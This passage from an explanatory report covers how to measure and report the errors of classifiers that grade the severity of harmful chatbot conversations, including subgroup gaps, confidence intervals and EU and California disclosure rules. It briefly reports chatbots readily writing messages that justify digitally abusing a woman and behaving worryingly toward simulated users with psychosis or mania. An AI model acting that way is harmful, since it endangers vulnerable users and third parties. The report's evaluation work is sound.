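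Sakai randomly split the data from two contests in half 1,000 times and checked how consistently each measure ranked the competing systems across the two halves. The closeness measure was the second least consistent of nine on one contest and in the middle on the other. It was also among the worst at detecting significant differences between systems. He recommends a weighted kappa that uses plain distances instead of squares, but warns that it gives zero to every system that always returns the same level. QWK, which he didn't test, has the same limitation.

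The table compares all the measures on the same 2,000 conversations. Lower is better for the two kinds of MAE, and higher is better for the rest.

| Grader | Macro-F1 | MAE | Macro MAE | Within one | QWK | Tau-b | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.712 | 0.135 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.654 | 0.600 | 0.886 |
| Classifier B | 0.710 | 0.037 | 0.617 | 0.98 | 0.673 | 0.869 | 0.931 |
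| Classifier C | 0.630 | 0.020 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.915 | 0.991 | 0.966 |
| Always "medium" | 0.049 | 0.920 | 0.667 | 1.00 | 0 | Undefined | 0.346 |
| Always "low" | 0.316 | 0.120 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0 | Undefined | 0.731 |

Only macro-averaged MAE puts Classifier A well ahead of Classifier B. Four of the six ordinal measures prefer Classifier B.

### Putting a price on each error

In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) answers the objection to equal spacing by arguing that ordered labels can legitimately be turned into numbers if there is an outside reason for each number. For instance, academic ranks are only ordered, but a university can replace each rank with its salary and calculate a sensible average. Sakai sees no practical problem with equal spacing, because anyone who dislikes the default weights can choose others.

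For a severity classifier, the natural outside reason is the harm each mistake does. A cost matrix states this harm for every combination of true and predicted level. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) uses the average cost per case as its main measure and treats MAE and QWK as supplements. Suppose that grading a conversation one level too high costs 1, and grading it one level too low costs u:

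| True level | Graded low | Graded medium | Graded high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium | u | 0 | 1 |
| High | 2u | u | 0 |

Classifier A's errors add up to 245 levels too high and 25 too low, so its average penalty is (245 + 25u) / 2,000. Classifier B's is 74u / 2,000 and Classifier C's is 40u / 2,000. When u is 1, these equal the MAE scores. Classifier A is better than B when u is above 5, and better than C when u is above about 16.

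So the choice between A and C depends on whether underestimating someone by a level is worse than 16 needless escalations, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Krishnan and colleagues write that too weak a response can miss the short period in which removing the means of suicide would save a life. They also warn that an excessive response can lead to an unwarranted involuntary evaluation, or take away a place where the person felt safe talking, and that either may deter the person from seeking help again. A false alarm can therefore harm the user as well as take up a reviewer's time, and much of the burden falls on the user rather than on the company that sets the matrix.

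False alarms also tire reviewers, who then give less attention to real alarms. A fixed cost matrix can't represent this effect because it assigns the same penalty to the thousandth false alarm as to the first.

When people can't agree on how serious each kind of error is, an evaluator can report ratings that are too high separately from ratings that are too low. *Stabilized Sparse Ordinal Regression for Medical Risk Stratification* (2014) did this for suicide risk among hospital patients. One of its algorithms rated 3,920 cases as moderate or high risk, 13.8% more than clinicians did, and wrongly rated 1,138 risky cases as low, 25.6% fewer than clinicians did. That is roughly 475 extra cases needing attention and 390 fewer missed. With little more than one extra case for each miss avoided, almost any plausible weighting of the two errors would favour the algorithm.

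*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) likewise reports one rate for emergency patients graded less urgent than a nurse had judged them and another for those graded more urgent. *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) builds the distinction into precision and recall by counting grades that are too low as false negatives and those that are too high as false positives.

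Pooling all levels again hides failures on rare emergencies, though. Classifier A grades 1.25% of all conversations too low and Classifier B 1.85%, a small difference given that B misses nearly every emergency. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on clinical cases from Nigerian primary care, instead measures the share of urgent cases that the model did not send to the lowest level. Classifier A scores 100% on this measure and Classifier B 7.5%. Classifier C also scores 100%, as does answering "medium" every time, so this measure needs to be reported with ordinary recall for the top level.

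| Measure | What it reveals | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | The typical size of an error | Failure at a rare level |
| Macro-averaged MAE | Large errors at rare levels | False alarms, and which level is failing |
| Within-one share | How often errors span two or more levels | Every adjacent error, and a classifier that always picks the middle |
| QWK | Agreement beyond chance, with distant errors counting most | A level that the classifier never predicts, and emergencies outweighed by many small errors |
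| Kendall's tau-b | Whether more serious conversations rank higher | Grades that are consistently too low or too high |
| Closeness evaluation measure | Errors across heavily populated parts of the scale | Dangerous confusion between two rare levels |
| Average cost | The total harm under stated costs | Disagreement about the costs |
| Separate rates for too high and too low | The direction of the errors | Failure at a rare level, unless each level has its own rates |

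## How do errors differ between groups of users and kinds of conversation?

Recall and precision for each severity level still pool all users, so they can be high even when the classifier does poorly on a small group. Suppose a test set has 100 severe conversations, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The classifier finds 81 of group A's, a recall of 0.90, but only 3 of group B's, a recall of 0.30. Pooled recall is 0.84, and it would still be 0.81 if the classifier missed all ten of group B's severe conversations.

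Calculating macro-F1 separately for each group doesn't solve the problem, because two groups can have the same score for very different reasons. In this example, each group has 100 conversations at each level:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Low, graded correctly | 100 | 100 |
| Medium, graded correctly | 40 | 100 |
| Severe, graded correctly | 100 | 40 |
| Grades of the other 60 | 30 low, 30 severe | 30 low, 30 medium |
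| F1 for low, medium, severe | 0.870, 0.571, 0.870 | 0.870, 0.870, 0.571 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

The classifier does poorly on group C's medium conversations and on group D's severe ones, including 30 emergencies that it grades as low. Pooling the two groups makes its performance look even better, with a macro-F1 of 0.794 that is higher than either group's own score, because each group's good results dilute the other's poor ones.

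An evaluator can divide test data by user (language, dialect or age), by conversation (length, purpose or role-play) or by the annotators who set the reference labels. A different language or type of conversation changes the text the classifier has to grade, while different annotators change which grades count as errors.

Most of the tests described here scored yes/no flags, so they measure whether a classifier detects harm in a group's messages but not whether it assigns the right severity level.

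### Languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available systems on short sentences in eleven languages, written or checked by native speakers. Each language had about 140 hateful sentences without slurs or swearing, and several hundred harmless ones that resembled hate, such as sentences that quoted an insult to reject it.

The table shows four of the languages and two of the systems. Both systems are guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe requests to chatbots.

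| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

In Hindi, both models flag fewer harmless sentences but miss more hateful ones than in any other language. Looking only at false alarms would therefore make the models seem to treat Hindi speakers best.

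A larger model can widen the performance gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each model ranks a hateful sentence above a harmless one, where 0.50 is guessing. From the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version, the average for nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and Hindi stayed at 0.54. Individual native speakers could judge the sentences, with an average recall over the two classes of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

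Sabadin and colleagues also argue that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers because it flags more harmless sentences in Arabic than in the other languages tested and misses a lot of hate. The evidence for the missed hate is stronger, since their own test shows that the differences in false alarms between languages could be due to chance.

The results also call for caution because the guard models weren't built to moderate hate speech, and the sentences in different languages aren't translations of each other, so some may be harder to classify. All three researchers work for or advise a company that develops harm detection systems. Still, the gap between a miss rate of 63% in Arabic and 9% in English would be hard to explain by these factors alone.

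### Dialect

The best-known findings on dialect date from 2019. According to Sabadin and colleagues, researchers found that year that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The labels were part of the cause, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect.

More recent models still handle African American English differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score chatbot replies during training, and found that they matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on White Mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight language models tended to continue African American English text in Standard American English. A severity classifier built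 on such models could plausibly misread the dialect too, but neither study measured how often it would mistake ordinary speech for harm.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, give more direct evidence. In 2021, four hate speech detectors correctly judged only 18% to 40% of sentences containing reclaimed slurs. The smallest Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, did better but still wrongly flagged 52% of them in Sabadin and colleagues' test.

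### Young users

*YouthSafe* (2025) tested safety tools on excerpts from young people's conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's moderation service found 5% of the risky excerpts, Meta's LLaMA Guard 3 found 8%, and Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, found 23%. A model the researchers trained on similar conversations found 89%.

These figures don't show that the tools work worse for young people than for adults. The study's definition of risk includes privacy problems and harm to a child's development, which a general moderation service may not try to catch. When the researchers gave another guard model, Aegis, the study's list of risks, its recall rose from 0.45 to 0.66.

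The broader definition can't explain all of the misses, because OpenAI's service missed 75% of the excerpts with toxic or abusive language, which it is meant to detect. In the category that combines self-harm, grooming and mental health, all three general tools missed more than 84% of excerpts.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one excerpt, a young person hopes to marry someone, and the chatbot's character says that might well happen if they keep putting in the effort. The annotators labeled this as undue influence, so the specially trained model's failure to flag it counted as an error, though many people would call the exchange harmless.

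### Kinds of conversation

Role-play causes false alarms. The model in *YouthSafe* flagged a scene in which a young person chats with a killer from a horror film about his other victims. The words are violent, but nobody is in danger. A service whose users write a lot of fiction could therefore have many more false alarms than the model's average suggests.

Zhang and colleagues assigned each of their synthetic dialogues one of eight intents, such as venting, avoiding the subject or testing the chatbot's limits. Average accuracy across the eight models they tested was lowest and least stable for recovery, where a user says they were in a dark place but now feel able to reach out, and explicit help-seeking, where a user asks what to do. This was true both when models classified the severity of the risk and when they classified the type of concern.

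The finding is worrying because a service can most easily reach people who ask for help. But each of these intents had only about 18 test dialogues, perhaps one of them severe, so the test can't show whether a model is more likely to miss an emergency when the user asks for help directly. The average also combines prompted and fine-tuned models, which made very different errors.

The labels may explain some of the errors on conversations about recovery. The experts had graded the original posts, not the dialogues, so a severe post could become a conversation about getting better and still keep its severe label. A classifier that graded this conversation as moderate would be marked wrong, even though it may have judged the person's condition correctly.

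Classifiers also have trouble when the harm depends on earlier messages. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment on abuse directed at people's identities, in which BERT's recall fell from 60.1% to 25.3% when recognising the abuse required earlier context. A test set of mostly self-contained messages would hide this weakness.

### Whose judgment sets the label

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people of different ages and ethnicities in the United States to rate the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They kept the ratings from 104 of them after checking for careless work. The conversations were deliberately difficult, because people had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies.

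The majority of the crowd disagreed with the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the crowd's judgment would therefore have an accuracy of 0.66 against the experts' labels, and most of its errors would look like missed harm.

Agreement within ethnic groups also differed, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. An evaluator who treats agreement as a sign of reliable labels could therefore favour a different group depending on which measure they use.

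The crowd in that study gave yes/no answers about different kinds of harm, so their ratings don't show how groups use a severity scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. Raters scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and experts separately marked each image as safe or unsafe. If raters use the scale as the experts would, the share of images the experts called unsafe should rise with each score.

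For East Asian raters, the share didn't rise consistently between scores 1 and 3, the middle levels of the scale. Subgroups of East Asian raters still separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. They seem to have agreed with the experts about which images were harmful, but not about what the middle scores meant. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) also found that young East Asian men gave lower scores to images that all the experts considered unsafe, while young Black women's scores roughly matched the experts' view.

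The choice of reference affected which raters differed from it most. When Mishra and colleagues used the other raters' judgment as the reference instead of the experts' labels, the subgroups that differed most were Black. If the same happens with conversations, changing the annotators could raise or lower a classifier's F1 for a middle severity level, even if the classifier's grades stayed the same.

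### Does a lower score mean unequal treatment?

A classifier can have a lower F1 for one group without treating that group worse. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups whose data differ. One reason is that F1 for the severe level is lower in a group where severe conversations are rarer, even if the classifier's error rates are the same in every group.

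Harmful chatbot behaviour is probably more common with some groups of users than with others. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users with various psychological vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots behaved most worryingly towards simulated users with psychosis or mania and least worryingly towards those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and their behaviour got worse as conversations went on. A classifier that graded the chatbots' behaviour would therefore tend to have higher precision for users with psychosis and for long conversations, even if it were no better at recognising harm in them.

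Comparing recall and false alarm rates removes this problem. Pfohl and colleagues show that if two groups differ only in how common harm is, and the classifier doesn't use group membership, both rates should be the same in each group. Prevalence therefore can't explain why Qwen3Guard misses so much more hate in Arabic than in English.

On a scale with several levels, false alarm rates can still differ between groups that the classifier treats alike. Suppose a classifier grades one in eight medium conversations as severe in every group, but never makes that mistake with low ones. Of 1,000 conversations that aren't severe in each group, 80 are medium in one group and 400 in the other. The false alarm rate for severe is then 1% in the first group and 5% in the second. It is safer to compare the groups' confusion matrices row by row, checking what share of each group's truly medium conversations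 the classifier graded as low, medium and severe.

Recall for severe cases can differ between groups for several reasons. One group may describe severe distress less explicitly, or the classifier may have been trained on few examples of that group's language. The reference labels may also be wrong. If annotators mistook a group's ordinary speech for severe harm, a classifier that graded it correctly would appear to miss severe cases. People who know the group's language well could regrade a sample without seeing the original labels, which would help separate label errors from classifier errors.

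Pfohl and colleagues also recommend weighting the data so that the comparison groups match on something that might explain the gap. If teenagers have longer conversations than adults, for example, the evaluator could give long adult conversations more weight. If the gap then disappears, it is associated with length. However, they warn that this check may not distinguish an unavoidable difference from a poor model. The classifier might be bad at long conversations, in which case teenagers would still get less protection.

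Equal scores across groups don't prove that a classifier treats those groups equally either. If annotators judge a dialect too harshly and the classifier learns to do the same, the classifier can score equally well for every group while raising more false alarms for speakers of that dialect.

### Choosing the groups and the error rates

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the decisions behind a subgroup analysis, using face recognition as its main example. Evaluators often choose a few groups that are already at a disadvantage, because errors can add to existing injustice. Looking at one characteristic at a time can hide the worst results. In one test of software that classified people's gender from photographs, error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall.

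Splitting a test set by several attributes at once can leave few conversations in each group. If 100 severe conversations were spread evenly over three languages and two age groups, each of the six combinations would have about 17, too few to estimate recall precisely. A developer with a small test set might do better to choose two or three comparisons in advance, such as English against the service's second most common language.

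The choice of error rate should depend on who bears the harm. For severe conversations, the most important figure is the share that the classifier misses, while for low-severity ones it is the share graded as severe, because those users may face an unwarranted intervention. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting error rates rather than success rates when errors cause the harm, since readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100%. They point out that false negative rates of 0.01 and 0.10 differ by only 0.09, but people in the group with the higher rate are ten times as likely to suffer the error.

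Evaluators must also decide whether to emphasise the gap between the best and worst groups or the worst group's own result. A gap can be small because the classifier performs badly for every group. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the safety classifier ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo. The gap was only six percentage points, but the classifier missed at least 94% of the prompts in both languages. A developer could also close a gap by making the classifier worse for the best-served group.

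Chance alone can also produce a gap between groups. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier's true error rate is 10% for each of ten groups, with 100 test cases per group, the expected gap between the best and worst observed rates is 9.2 percentage points. To allow for this, they repeatedly shuffle the results among the groups and see how large a gap appears by chance. They recommend reporting both the gap and the worst group's error rate. For a crisis service, the worst group's miss rate seems more important than the gap, because it measures how much protection those users get.

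### When group membership is unknown or sensitive

Many services don't know their users' ethnicity, dialect or age, and may have good reasons not to ask. A dataset that links ethnicity to conversations about suicide could do serious harm if it leaked. Barocas and colleagues note that some people may not want anyone to evaluate their group, whatever the possible benefits.

Guessing membership from the text avoids asking, but it imposes a label on people and can hide the problem. Take groups A and B from the first example, with recalls of 0.90 and 0.30. Suppose a dialect detector correctly identifies 8 of group B's 10 severe conversations but also assigns 9 of group A's 90 to group B. If its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the apparent recall for group B is

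(8 × 0.30 + 9 × 0.90) / 17 = 0.62

The apparent recall for group A is 0.89, so a true gap of 0.60 looks like 0.27.

A service can usually identify a conversation's language, script and length, and whether it is role-play, without learning who the user is. Dialect and age are harder to observe. For these, the service could pay volunteers to describe their own background and write test conversations, although Barocas and colleagues warn that this places more of the work on people who are already disadvantaged. Sabadin and colleagues suggest having native speakers write pairs of messages that look alike but differ in whether they do harm. For example, "don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. If a classifier is given the context and still grades both conversations the same, it is relying only on the wording.

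## What should an evaluation report, and on how many cases?

Zhang and colleagues' test set seems to have contained only eight severe dialogues, and four of the models found all of them. That is encouraging, but a model that misses one severe dialogue in ten on average would still find all eight 43% of the time. Readers need to know how much the score could have changed with eight different severe dialogues.

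### What eight cases can show

A confidence interval gives a range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the result. If a classifier finds k of n true cases, so that its measured recall is p = k/n, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For a perfect score, the lower end simplifies to n / (n + 3.84), which is 0.68 for eight cases. (The figure of 63% given earlier for the same result comes from a more cautious method, the exact binomial interval.)

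| Model | Severe dialogues found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 68–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 of 8 | 53–98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 of 8 | 41–93% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0 of 8 | 0–32% |

The first three intervals overlap too much to rank those models. But RoBERTa's interval ends below all the others, so eight cases are enough to show that it is much worse at finding severe dialogues.

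An evaluator can also choose a margin of error first and then calculate how many cases are needed. Estimating a recall near p to within a margin h takes about p(1 − p)(1.96/h)² true cases. For a recall near 0.80 and a margin of 0.10, that is 0.16 × 384, or about 61 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 246. If one conversation in a thousand is severe, a random sample would need about 61,000 conversations to contain 61 severe ones.

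Even with 61 cases, an estimate of recall is still quite uncertain. Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD had a recall of 59.4% on 64 concerning exchanges, with an interval from 47.1% to 70.5%, so SHIELD may miss more than half of such exchanges or fewer than a third.

Even a classifier that makes no mistakes on severe cases needs 35 of them before the lower end of the interval for its recall reaches 0.90. Telling a recall of 0.80 from one of 0.90 takes about 200 severe cases per classifier, if each classifier grades a different sample and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

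### Resampling the test set

The Wilson formula works for recall and precision because each is a proportion. F1 and macro-F1 combine several counts that vary together, so evaluators usually use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the score, repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results.

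Krishnan and colleagues resampled their 516 forum posts 2,000 times. Claude Haiku 4.5's macro-F1 of 0.562 had an interval from 0.519 to 0.599, well above the moderation service's interval of 0.354 to 0.439. Claude Fable 5's interval, 0.478 to 0.559, overlaps with Haiku's. The overlap doesn't prove the two are equally good, because both graded the same posts, and many of the same ones were probably difficult for both. It would be better to calculate the difference between the two models' macro-F1 in every resample and report an interval for that difference.

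Akpinar and colleagues compared two of their detectors in this way. They also resampled responses from the same test case as a group, because related responses provide less evidence than independent ones. An evaluator with several conversations per user should resample by user.

An evaluator can resample a test set with several severity levels either as a whole or within each level. Krishnan and colleagues drew from all 516 posts together, so the number of Ideation posts would usually have varied between about 40 and 68. Resampling within each level would have kept it at 54. Drawing from the whole set suits a random sample, in which the number of cases at each level was itself a matter of chance, while resampling within levels suits a test set whose designer fixed those numbers. Resampling within levels also ensures that rare levels appear in every resample. If a test set has only three severe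 cases, about 5% of resamples drawn from the whole set contain none.

Krishnan and colleagues give intervals for macro-F1, QWK and accuracy, but not for the individual levels, where the uncertainty is greatest. Claude Haiku 4.5's interval for macro-F1 is 0.08 wide, while an interval for recall on Ideation, which has 54 posts, could be as wide as 0.26.

The bootstrap has a serious weakness with small samples, because it can only reuse errors already in the data. If a model found all eight severe dialogues, its recall is 1.00 in every resample, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. Neither method accounts for mistaken reference labels or for differences between test conversations and real ones.

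### A macro-F1 from 24 outputs

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six chatbots to write messages justifying digital abuse of a woman, such as tracking her location. They tested whether the chatbots complied more readily when the request called her "my wife" than when it called her a stranger. Each of the 9,600 replies had to be labelled as a refusal, compliance with a warning, or plain compliance.

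People labelled 240 replies. The researchers trained BERT on 192, tuned it on 24 and tested it on the remaining 24. They report a macro-F1 of 0.91, with a bootstrap interval from 0.86 to 0.95. The classifier then labelled about 85% of the full collection.

The reported scores don't fit the size of the test set. It contained nine refusals, so the classifier's recall for refusals could have been 0.89 (8/9) or 1.00 (9/9), but not the reported 0.93. The same figure is impossible for the eight cases of plain compliance. These scores could be averages over several training runs, but the supplement describes only one test of one classifier.

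The interval is also too narrow. With three categories of nearly equal size, a macro-F1 of 0.91 on 24 outputs means about two mistakes. About 12% of resamples, or (22/24)²⁴, would leave out both mistakes and have a perfect score. Since a 95% interval cuts off only the highest 2.5%, its upper end would have to be 1.00. The lower end would be about 0.8. An interval as narrow as the reported one would require about 150 outputs.

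The study's main result probably holds, because four of the chatbots refused fewer than 1% of requests and the other two refused more than 90%, a gap too large for any plausible classifier error to explain. Lyu and colleagues also had one person check about 1,440 labels, chosen mainly because the classifier was unsure or the results looked unusual, and 97.2% were correct. Two people rechecked all 196 replies from ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the study counted as compliance, and agreed with the label every time.

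That second check would catch refusals mislabelled as compliance, but not compliance mislabelled as refusal. The study counted 54 of Claude's replies as compliance and 1,546 as refusals. If 1% of those refusals were really compliance, the compliance count would rise by about 15. The 24 test outputs can't rule out an error rate that small, so the finer comparisons depend much more on the classifier's accuracy than the main result does.

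### Sixty cells

Dividing a test set into groups greatly increases the number of cases it needs. Four severity levels, five languages and three age bands make 60 cells. With 61 conversations in each, the test set would need 3,660 conversations, including 915 severe ones. Random sampling would be impractical for the smaller cells. If a language accounts for 5% of traffic, an age band for 20% of conversations in that language, and severe cases for 0.1% of those, one conversation in 100,000 belongs in that cell.

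A multilevel model makes better use of sparse data by estimating all the cells together. It can describe recall in each cell, usually on a log-odds scale, as the sum of an overall level, effects for language and age band, and an adjustment for their combination. It assumes that the language effects come from a common distribution and estimates from the data how widely they vary. The estimate for a cell with three severe conversations from Spanish-speaking teenagers then also uses the results for other Spanish speakers and other teenagers.

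A simplified version with one set of groups shows how this works. The model moves each group's measured recall towards the overall recall:

estimate = overall recall + w × (group's recall − overall recall)

w = τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the overall recall, n is the number of true cases in the group, and τ is the standard deviation of true recall between groups. In the earlier example, the classifier found 3 of the 10 severe conversations in group B. If overall recall is 0.80 and τ is 0.10, w is 0.38 and the estimate is 0.61. If it had found 30 of 100, w would be 0.86 and the estimate 0.37.

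Pooled estimates are, on average, closer to the truth than raw scores, because an extreme score in a tiny group is often partly luck. But they can also make a real failure look milder. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 10 is 11% to 60%, and the pooled estimate of 61% lies just above it. Pooling this strongly in effect treats a recall as low as 0.30 as very unlikely. Three age bands or five languages are also too few to estimate well how much groups vary. An evaluator who pools should therefore publish the raw counts too, and avoid using a pooled estimate to reassure a group whose own result is alarming.

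### What to report

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Full confusion matrix, in counts | Readers can see where the errors go and calculate any measure the evaluator left out |
| Precision, recall and F1 for each level, with support and intervals | An average can hide a failing level, and a perfect score may rest on eight cases |
| The formula for macro-F1, and how it treats levels missing from the test | Two formulas share the name and can rank classifiers differently |
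| At least one measure that uses the order of the levels | F1 doesn't distinguish a near miss from a distant one |
| Recall at the most serious level, and the rate of needless escalation | A developer can easily improve either one by making the other worse |
| How the conversations were chosen, and the expected prevalence of each level in use | Precision on an enriched test set is usually too flattering |
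| Agreement between annotators at each level | A low score may partly reflect disputed labels |
| The same scores for groups chosen in advance, with cells too small to judge marked as such | Pooled scores hide small groups, and readers may take a missing result for a good one |

The confusion matrix is the most useful item to report, and publishing it takes no extra work because an evaluator already needs it to calculate everything else. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found a related problem in platforms' transparency reports, which often give separate figures for moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions, with no way to relate them. Readers have the same problem when precision comes from one test and recall from another.

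Krishnan and colleagues plan to improve their sampling in a follow-up collection by adding ordinary posts with no self-harm content and recording each post's chance of selection. They also plan to report detection separately from severity and to measure precision at a fixed alert budget, meaning the share of alerts that are genuine when reviewers can read only a set number. A service with a small review team would find this measure easier to use than an F1 score.

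Measuring agreement at each severity level requires more double-graded cases than most studies have. Estimating agreement near 0.80 to within 0.10 takes about 61 cases per level, or roughly 250 on a four-level scale, whereas Krishnan and colleagues double-graded 20.

### A sample report

Here is a report on Classifier A and its 2,000 conversations. As before, the service and its numbers are invented.

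| True level | Graded low | Graded medium | Graded high | Support | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,575 | 225 | 0 | 1,800 | 0.987 (0.981–0.992) | 0.875 (0.859–0.889) | 0.928 (0.919–0.937) |
| Medium | 20 | 120 | 20 | 160 | 0.343 (0.295–0.394) | 0.750 (0.678–0.811) | 0.471 (0.429–0.512) |
| High | 0 | 5 | 35 | 40 | 0.636 (0.504–0.751) | 0.875 (0.739–0.945) | 0.737 (0.653–0.821) |

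The intervals for precision and recall are Wilson intervals. Those for F1 and macro-F1 approximate the result of resampling within levels.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Macro-F1, as the plain average of the F1 scores | 0.712 (0.675–0.749) |
| Macro-averaged MAE | 0.167 levels |
| High conversations missed | 5 of 40, all graded medium |
| Needless escalation to high | 20 of 1,960 (1.0%) |
| Any grade above the true level | 245 of 1,960 (12.5%) |
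| Sampling | Enriched, with the number of cases at each level fixed in advance |
| Expected mix in use | 99% low, 0.9% medium, 0.1% high |
| Expected precision in use | 0.05 for medium, 0.44 for high |
| Expected macro-F1 in use | 0.538 |
| Second annotator gave the same grade | Low 57 of 60, medium 42 of 60, high 35 of 40 |

The service chose one comparison in advance, between its two main languages, and decided not to judge any cell with fewer than 20 true cases. The table shows recall. A full report would also include the confusion matrix for each language.

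| True level | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,320 of 1,500 (0.86–0.90) | 255 of 300 (0.81–0.89) |
| Medium | 93 of 120 (0.69–0.84) | 27 of 40 (0.52–0.80) |
| High | 27 of 30 (0.74–0.97) | 8 of 10, too few to judge |

A manager reading this would learn that most alerts at the medium level will be false, that annotators often disagree about that level, and that nobody yet knows how well the classifier finds emergencies in Spanish conversations.

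The report would also be enough to choose between Classifiers A and B. B's macro-F1 of 0.710 is well within A's interval, but B found only 3 of the 40 high-severity conversations, which puts its recall between 0.03 and 0.20, while A's is between 0.74 and 0.95. Forty cases would be too few to rank two similar classifiers, but they are enough here because the difference in recall is so large.

### What existing rules require

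California law doesn't require companies to publish anything this detailed. Senate Bill 243 as enacted (California Legislature, *CA SB243*) doesn't require operators of companion chatbots to publish how often their methods for measuring suicidal ideation fail. The operators' annual report to the state covers matters such as protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and may include only the items listed in the law. Error rates aren't listed, so a company that wanted to disclose them would have to do so elsewhere.

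An earlier version of the bill went further. It would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation, submit to regular independent audits, and publish a summary of the audit results, according to *SB 243*, an analysis of that version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Of these requirements, only the audits could have uncovered errors. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* explains, in discussing Meta's disclosures, that counts of what an automated system did can't reveal its mistakes because someone has to judge whether each decision was right.

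The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but exempts small firms. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) criticised the word "accuracy" as vague. In its literal sense, accuracy is a poor measure for rare harms, and the law doesn't specify the test data or who decides the correct answers. They warned that companies could publish deficient reports and still comply with the law.

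The reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires companies to give accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system and explain how they calculated them. "Where possible", companies should also describe how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories. The template doesn't require supports, intervals or a breakdown by severity level.

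Its instructions also specify recall "for automatically removed content", but a company can't calculate recall from removed content alone. It also has to sample the posts it left up and have people grade them for violations.

Article 42 of the DSA, in Prighter's copy of the text, also requires a breakdown of the accuracy indicators by official EU language, but only from very large online platforms. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). All three must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Read literally, Article 42 requires the language breakdown from Reddit and Roblox but not from ChatGPT.

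It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to its search function and that many questions will be answered only as the Commission begins supervising it. The duties might not cover a classifier that detects distress in an ordinary chat.

Voluntary guidance comes closer to the standard above. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, a format for documenting AI models. Model cards report results for relevant groups and their combinations, with confidence intervals where possible. Barocas and colleagues' guidance on disaggregated evaluation also covers how to choose the groups and report error rates. Neither was designed for ordered severity levels, so an evaluator would still have to add the confusion matrix and an ordinal measure.

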